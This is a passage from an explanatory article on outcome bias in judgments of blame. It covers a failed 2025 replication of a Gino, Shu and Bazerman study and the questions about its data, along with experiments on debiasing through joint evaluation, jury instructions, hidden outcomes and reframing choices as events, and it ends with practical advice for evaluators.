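In this example, the outcome raises condemnation by 0.7 points on average, which is the simple outcome effect. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

An interaction is much harder to detect than a simple effect, because the estimate combines the errors of four separate group averages. With equal groups, N participants in total and a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors are:

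- simple outcome effect: 2σ / √N
- interaction: 4σ / √N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the outcome effect. If ratings within each condition have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an experiment needs about 144 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the outcome effect of 0.7 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 784 to have the same chance of detecting the interaction of 0.6. An experiment with 300 participants would therefore probably find the outcome effect and miss the interaction, even if both were real.

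### The failed replication of 2025

Li, Moore and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* and report that their key preregistered analysis did not confirm the original result. The four authors included Bazerman and Don Moore, who had written *No harm, no foul* with Bazerman and Gino. An online atlas of replications kept by FORRT, an open-science group, lists the 2025 study as the only replication of the 2010 paper, *Nameless+harmless=blameless*, and records it as failed.

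The original study found an effect of the outcome, and a larger effect when the victim was identified. The failed replication is evidence against the two findings together, but the label "failed" is too coarse to show that the outcome made no difference by itself. The failure is also not direct evidence about the other four studies in the paper, although Bazerman describes Study 2 as representative of them.

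Bazerman cannot provide the data for this paper. Readers weighing a failed replication against the original result therefore cannot check the size of the original sample, rerun the analysis or see whether the result depended on a few unusual answers.

### Where the data came from

His account appears on the website of Many Co-Authors, a project that some of Gino's collaborators started in 2023 to record who had collected and kept the data for the papers they wrote with her. Co-authors answer three questions about each study: whether Gino was involved in collecting the data, whether they ever had the raw data, and whether they have the data needed to reproduce the published results. For all five studies in the 2010 paper, Bazerman answered yes to the first question and no to the other two. The third co-author, Lisa Shu, has answered the questions but has not made her answers public.

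In a message dated 25 February 2025, Bazerman mentions the failed replication and says he has "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stands by them. His statement covers only the 2010 paper, not *No harm, no foul*.

His lack of raw data is not unusual. When the project published its first findings in November 2023, it listed 56 papers for which co-authors said Gino had been involved in collecting data. For about 60% of these papers, none of the co-authors who replied had access to the raw data. These figures are not evidence of wrongdoing, because in many collaborations one person runs the studies and the others see only the results. Gino objected that the project unfairly singled her out, and said one researcher had wrongly reported that she collected the data for one paper.

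The project grew out of a wider dispute over Gino's work. In 2021 Data Colada, a team of three behavioural scientists who investigate faulty research, told Harvard about anomalies in four of her other papers. A Harvard investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct, and the university revoked her tenure and dismissed her in May 2025. Gino denies falsifying data. In *Out of Scope*, published on her website Francesca v Harvard, she writes: "I'm innocent, and I seek to prove it." She sued Harvard and Data Colada, but a judge dismissed her claims against Data Colada in 2024 and ruled for Harvard on all her remaining claims in November 2026.

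The four papers, all now retracted, concern signing forms honestly, feeling inauthentic, dishonesty and creativity, and professional networking. They do not include *No harm, no foul* or *Nameless + harmless = blameless*. The 2010 paper is in doubt because its replication failed and there are no data to check it against. Both reasons would remain even if Gino were cleared of every allegation about the four retracted papers.

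## Attempts to reduce the bias

Most of Kneer and Machery's participants treated a lucky and an unlucky mother alike once they saw both. Side-by-side judgment may therefore be a practical way to reduce outcome bias, since managers often assess several people at once. However, Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, found that it made the bias worse when the two people differed in their intentions as well as their luck.

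### Fair intentions with bad results

In these experiments, one person had fair intentions but caused an unfavourable result, and another had selfish intentions but caused a favourable one. Some participants judged only one of them (separate evaluation), and others judged both together (joint evaluation).

In an invented example, Carol and David each have $10, and a ticket drawn from a box decides how much of it a stranger gets. Carol picks a box in which most tickets give the stranger half, but draws one that gives him nothing. David picks a box in which most tickets give the stranger nothing, but draws one that gives him half. People will prefer Carol if they judge by intentions and David if they judge by results.

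There was some reason to expect joint evaluation to reduce outcome bias. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet (2016) reports that people making hiring and promotion decisions focus more on individual performance when they compare candidates, and more on group stereotypes when they see one candidate at a time. Comparison might likewise draw attention to intentions. Sezer and colleagues predicted that joint evaluators would give outcomes less weight, but in Experiment 1 joint evaluators gave outcomes more weight.

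Participants acted on such judgments in Experiments 2a and 2b. In 2a they rewarded and punished the two people, and in 2b they assessed how valuable it would be to deal with them repeatedly in future. Separate evaluators paid more attention to intentions in both. The result of 2b is harder to defend. A participant who rewards David can say that he did leave the stranger better off, but that doesn't justify choosing him as a future partner, because Carol will probably pick the fair box again and there is no reason to expect her bad luck to continue.

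In Experiment 3, third parties recommended how to allocate funds among investment managers. They too were less biased by outcomes when they evaluated managers separately.

In Experiment 4, Sezer and colleagues made intentions more prominent before participants learned the outcomes, and this helped joint evaluators overcome the bias. The researchers infer that seeing two people together had made it harder to attend to what each of them intended.

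Suppose a fair intention adds *i* points to a rating and a good outcome adds *o* points. If Carol had only the fair intention and David had only the good outcome, her rating exceeds his by *i* − *o*. If joint evaluation reduces her lead, either *o* has risen or *i* has fallen, and comparing only these two people cannot show which. The success of Experiment 4 suggests that *i* had fallen, in which case reminding evaluators about intentions may help more than telling them to disregard results.

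Gino co-authored this paper, but the doubts about her data do not apply to it in the same way. On the Many Co-Authors website, Sezer, Zhang and Bazerman all say that Gino was not involved in collecting data for any of the five experiments. Zhang adds, in a message dated August 2023, that she and Sezer collected and analysed all the data and that only the two of them had access to the surveys and data files. This removes one reason for distrust, though it is no substitute for a replication. The team also published a result that contradicted their own prediction, which is mildly reassuring.

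### When comparison helps

The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if people comparing two cases focus on whichever difference is easiest to see. Kneer and Machery's two mothers differ only in luck, which many people reject as a reason for blame once they notice it. Carol and David differ in both their intentions and their results. The results are easier to compare, because one stranger has $5 and the other has nothing, whereas to compare intentions, a participant has to work out what each box would probably have produced.

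This is an inference, since the two teams also used different stories and measures. A direct test would vary only whether the two people had the same intention. If the inference is right, ranking employees side by side in performance reviews could reward luck more than assessing them one at a time would, because reviews usually compare people who made different decisions and got different results.

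### Instructions in an audit lawsuit

Courts can instruct the people who decide cases. In *Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (2002), Clarkson, Emby and Watt tested several instructions meant to reduce outcome bias, using a lawsuit against an auditor. The auditor has issued an unqualified opinion, meaning he found no significant problem with a company's accounts, but a fraud he missed later comes to light. The evaluator, who knows about the fraud from the start, has to decide whether the audit was negligent.

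Clarkson and colleagues found that warning evaluators that the outcome might bias them had only a weak effect. Two stronger instructions significantly reduced the outcome effect. One stressed that letting the outcome affect the assessment is a mistake in reasoning, and the other stressed how serious the evaluation was. The researchers conclude that the effect may be partly cognitive, because people misunderstand the task, and partly motivational, because they don't try hard enough.

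The first instruction practically gives evaluators the answer, so some may have changed their ratings to comply without changing their minds, though that might be enough for a court. The instruction about seriousness does not indicate which rating is right, so compliance is less likely to explain its success. That success fits the idea in *No harm, no foul* that careful thought can override a first reaction.

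The plain warning may have had a weak effect because many people, like most participants in the 2023 bypass replication, think that outcomes should count and so have no reason to resist their influence.

Kadous (2001), in *Improving Jurors' Evaluations of Auditors in Negligence Cases*, proposed that jurors feel bad when they learn of the loss and treat that feeling as evidence of how much the auditor is to blame. If so, a juror could understand a warning about outcome bias and still feel that the auditor had done something wrong.

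At least one remedy has worked on professional judges. *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (1997) reports that judges rated an auditor's performance lower when they knew of a bad outcome. With one of the methods tested, the ratings were significantly more favourable and essentially the same as those of judges who had heard no outcome, which shows that the method did not simply make judges lenient. However, it was meant to reduce hindsight bias, and a method that corrects beliefs about what an auditor could have foreseen may not help when the evaluator already knows the odds.

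### Events instead of choices

Savani and King (2015), in *Perceiving outcomes as determined by external forces*, tried to change how people think about outcomes in general. They argue that a key cause of outcome bias is that people fail to appreciate how much outside forces determine results. A description of someone's day can present it as a series of choices ("she took the early train") or as a series of events ("the early train was running"), and the second version allows more for the influence of outside forces.

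In the first experiment, participants who interpreted a person's dealings with the environment as events showed less outcome bias in a medical decision task than those who interpreted them as actions or choices. In the other two experiments, participants recalled events, actions or choices from their own past. Those who recalled events showed less bias about a risky decision in one experiment and in an ethical judgment in the other. The method is unusual because the interpretation and recall tasks don't involve the case that participants judge afterwards, so participants are unlikely to be giving the answer they think the researchers want.

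A difference between the groups may mean that thinking about events reduced the bias or that thinking about choices increased it. There might also be a side effect, since someone who sees results as the work of outside forces might excuse a careless surgeon as well as an unlucky one. A good remedy should make evaluators less sensitive to luck without making them less sensitive to the quality of the decision, and testing for that requires varying both.

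### Paying to punish

Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, studied outcome bias in a game played for money. One player, the principal, has $7 and wins another $6 if a die lands on one of her winning numbers. She starts with one winning number, and the other player, the agent, can use his $13 to buy her up to four more at $0.50 each. The principal sees how many he bought and can then punish him by taking up to $4 from him, paying $0.25 for every $1 she takes. Because the agent cannot influence the roll and the principal already knows how many numbers he bought, she learns nothing more about his effort from the roll.

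The first sessions involved 266 students, who played 13 rounds with a new random partner each time. When principals saw the roll before deciding, they punished agents $0.67 less after a win than after a loss. Each extra number the agent bought reduced the punishment by $0.36, so a win reduced it by as much as buying nearly two more numbers (0.67 / 0.36 ≈ 1.9).

Brownback and Kuhn then changed who saw the roll and who did the punishing.

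| Who punishes | Reduction for a lucky roll | Reduction for each number bought |
|---|---|---|
| Principal who sees the roll | $0.67 | $0.36 |
| Principal who cannot see the roll | none | $0.57 |
| Principal who chooses whether to see it | $0.29 | $0.07 |
| Third party who sees the roll | $0.28 | $0.20 |

Hiding the roll until after the punishment necessarily removed the bias. It also seems to have made principals respond 58% more strongly to effort, though this is uncertain (p = 0.08, or 0.13 after accounting for treatments being assigned to whole sessions). If this effect is real, it matters for incentives, because punishment changed how agents behaved. Taking $1 from an agent who had bought fewer than four numbers led him to buy 0.12 more in the next round, whereas taking $1 from one who had bought all four led him to buy about 0.2 fewer.

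Many principals did not protect themselves from the bias when they had the chance. When looking was free, about 90% chose to see the roll before deciding on the punishment, although they would learn the result afterwards anyway. When looking cost $0.25, 30% paid. Having the choice also led principals to almost ignore effort. They reacted less to luck too, but not clearly less than principals who always saw the roll.

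Agents understood the bias better. When they controlled whether the principal saw the roll, they revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses, and 64% were willing to pay to reveal a win. Showing a win reduced the punishment by $0.44 compared with hiding it, while showing a loss made no significant difference. The principals knew only that they might or might not see the roll, so they had no particular reason to be suspicious when an agent hid it.

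Having third parties decide the punishment did not remove the bias either. Brownback and Kuhn recruited 99 people online, who could spend some of their own $3.50 to punish agents. They punished less than the principals did overall, but luck still influenced them. Because they had nothing to gain or lose from the roll, disappointment at losing $6 cannot explain their bias. Brownback and Kuhn calculate that, relative to the spread of effort, luck influenced the third parties as much as it influenced the principals. But a lucky roll reduced punishment by as much as buying 1.4 more numbers did among third parties (0.28 / 0.20), compared with 1.9 among principals, so the third parties may have been slightly fairer.

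In the journal version, Brownback and Kuhn call both information control and third-party judgment "ineffective". Information control was ineffective only when participants controlled the information. When the experimenters withheld the roll, the bias disappeared. The working paper also mentions an exception for third parties, who avoided basing punishment on luck when they could choose what to see.

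### Luck and beliefs about character

These results may arise because people take luck as a sign of character. Brownback and Kuhn showed another 100 people what an agent had bought in one round and how the die had landed. They offered $1 to anyone who could guess the agent's average purchase over all 13 rounds to within 0.1. Participants guessed 0.16 numbers higher after a win, even though they had seen the purchase.

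Brownback and Kuhn suggest that people count the same evidence twice. Their model can be worked through in three steps:

- Suppose an agent's average purchase, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4. The chance of a win is (1 + θ) / 6, so a win is evidence of a generous agent. Someone who sees only a win should raise their estimate of θ from 2 to about 2.44.
- Someone who knows that the agent bought two numbers this time should estimate 2 whether the roll wins or loses, because the purchase fixed the odds and the die did the rest.
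- Someone who treats the purchase and the roll as separate pieces of evidence will estimate about 2.06 after a win and 1.94 after a loss.

The gap in the last step is 0.11 before rounding, close to the 0.16 that Brownback and Kuhn observed. But these mistaken beliefs are too small to explain the punishments. Each number bought raised the guesses by 0.46, so a win affected beliefs about as much as buying a third of a number would (0.16 / 0.46 ≈ 0.35), while it affected third parties' punishments as much as buying 1.4 numbers. If people punished agents purely for the character they attributed to them, beliefs would account for only about a quarter of the effect of luck. Correcting those beliefs would therefore probably leave most of the bias in place.

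### Steps for an evaluator

The best-supported way to reduce outcome bias is to judge the decision before learning its outcome and to make that judgment final. Brownback and Kuhn's hidden roll worked because principals could not revise the punishment afterwards. A note that the evaluator can still change offers less protection, since estimating the risk beforehand did not reliably reduce the outcome's effect on blame in Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments.

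Writing down what each person intended and knew is still sensible when the evaluator must see the result before deciding. Experiment 4 by Sezer and colleagues supports this for evaluators comparing two people, although making intentions prominent in an experiment is not quite the same as keeping a written record.

Someone other than the evaluator or the person under review should control when the result arrives. An employee who chooses when to report to the boss can do what the agents did with the die. A fixed reporting date would prevent this. Some legal systems already withhold facts from decision makers. Brownback and Kuhn cite the collateral source rule, which in most American states keeps jurors from learning whether a plaintiff has already received compensation. A court could not easily hide the harm, because there would usually be no lawsuit without it.

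When an evaluator reviews several people, it is probably better to assess each decision separately before ranking them. Comparison is more useful for checking a single harsh verdict. The evaluator can imagine a colleague who made the same choice and was lucky, and ask whether that person would deserve the same rating. Kneer and Machery's results support this for real pairs of cases, but an imagined colleague may be less vivid.

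A bare warning did little in the audit case, so organisations that rely on guidance should explain why the outcome is irrelevant and why the assessment matters. They should not expect much from general training. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of teaching students to resist many kinds of bias. The average benefit was small (g = 0.26, on a scale similar to Cohen's d), and every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its own methods. It is also uncertain whether the benefit lasts outside the classroom.

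Evaluators still have reason to consider results. A manager rarely knows as much as the principal in the die game did, so a failed project may be evidence of careless work. A reasonable compromise would be to let evaluators change their first judgment only when they can name something the result revealed about what the person knew or did. For example, they could change it because the failure revealed that she had skipped a safety check, but not just because the project failed. This rule follows from Baron and Hershey's point about actor information, but these experiments did not test it.
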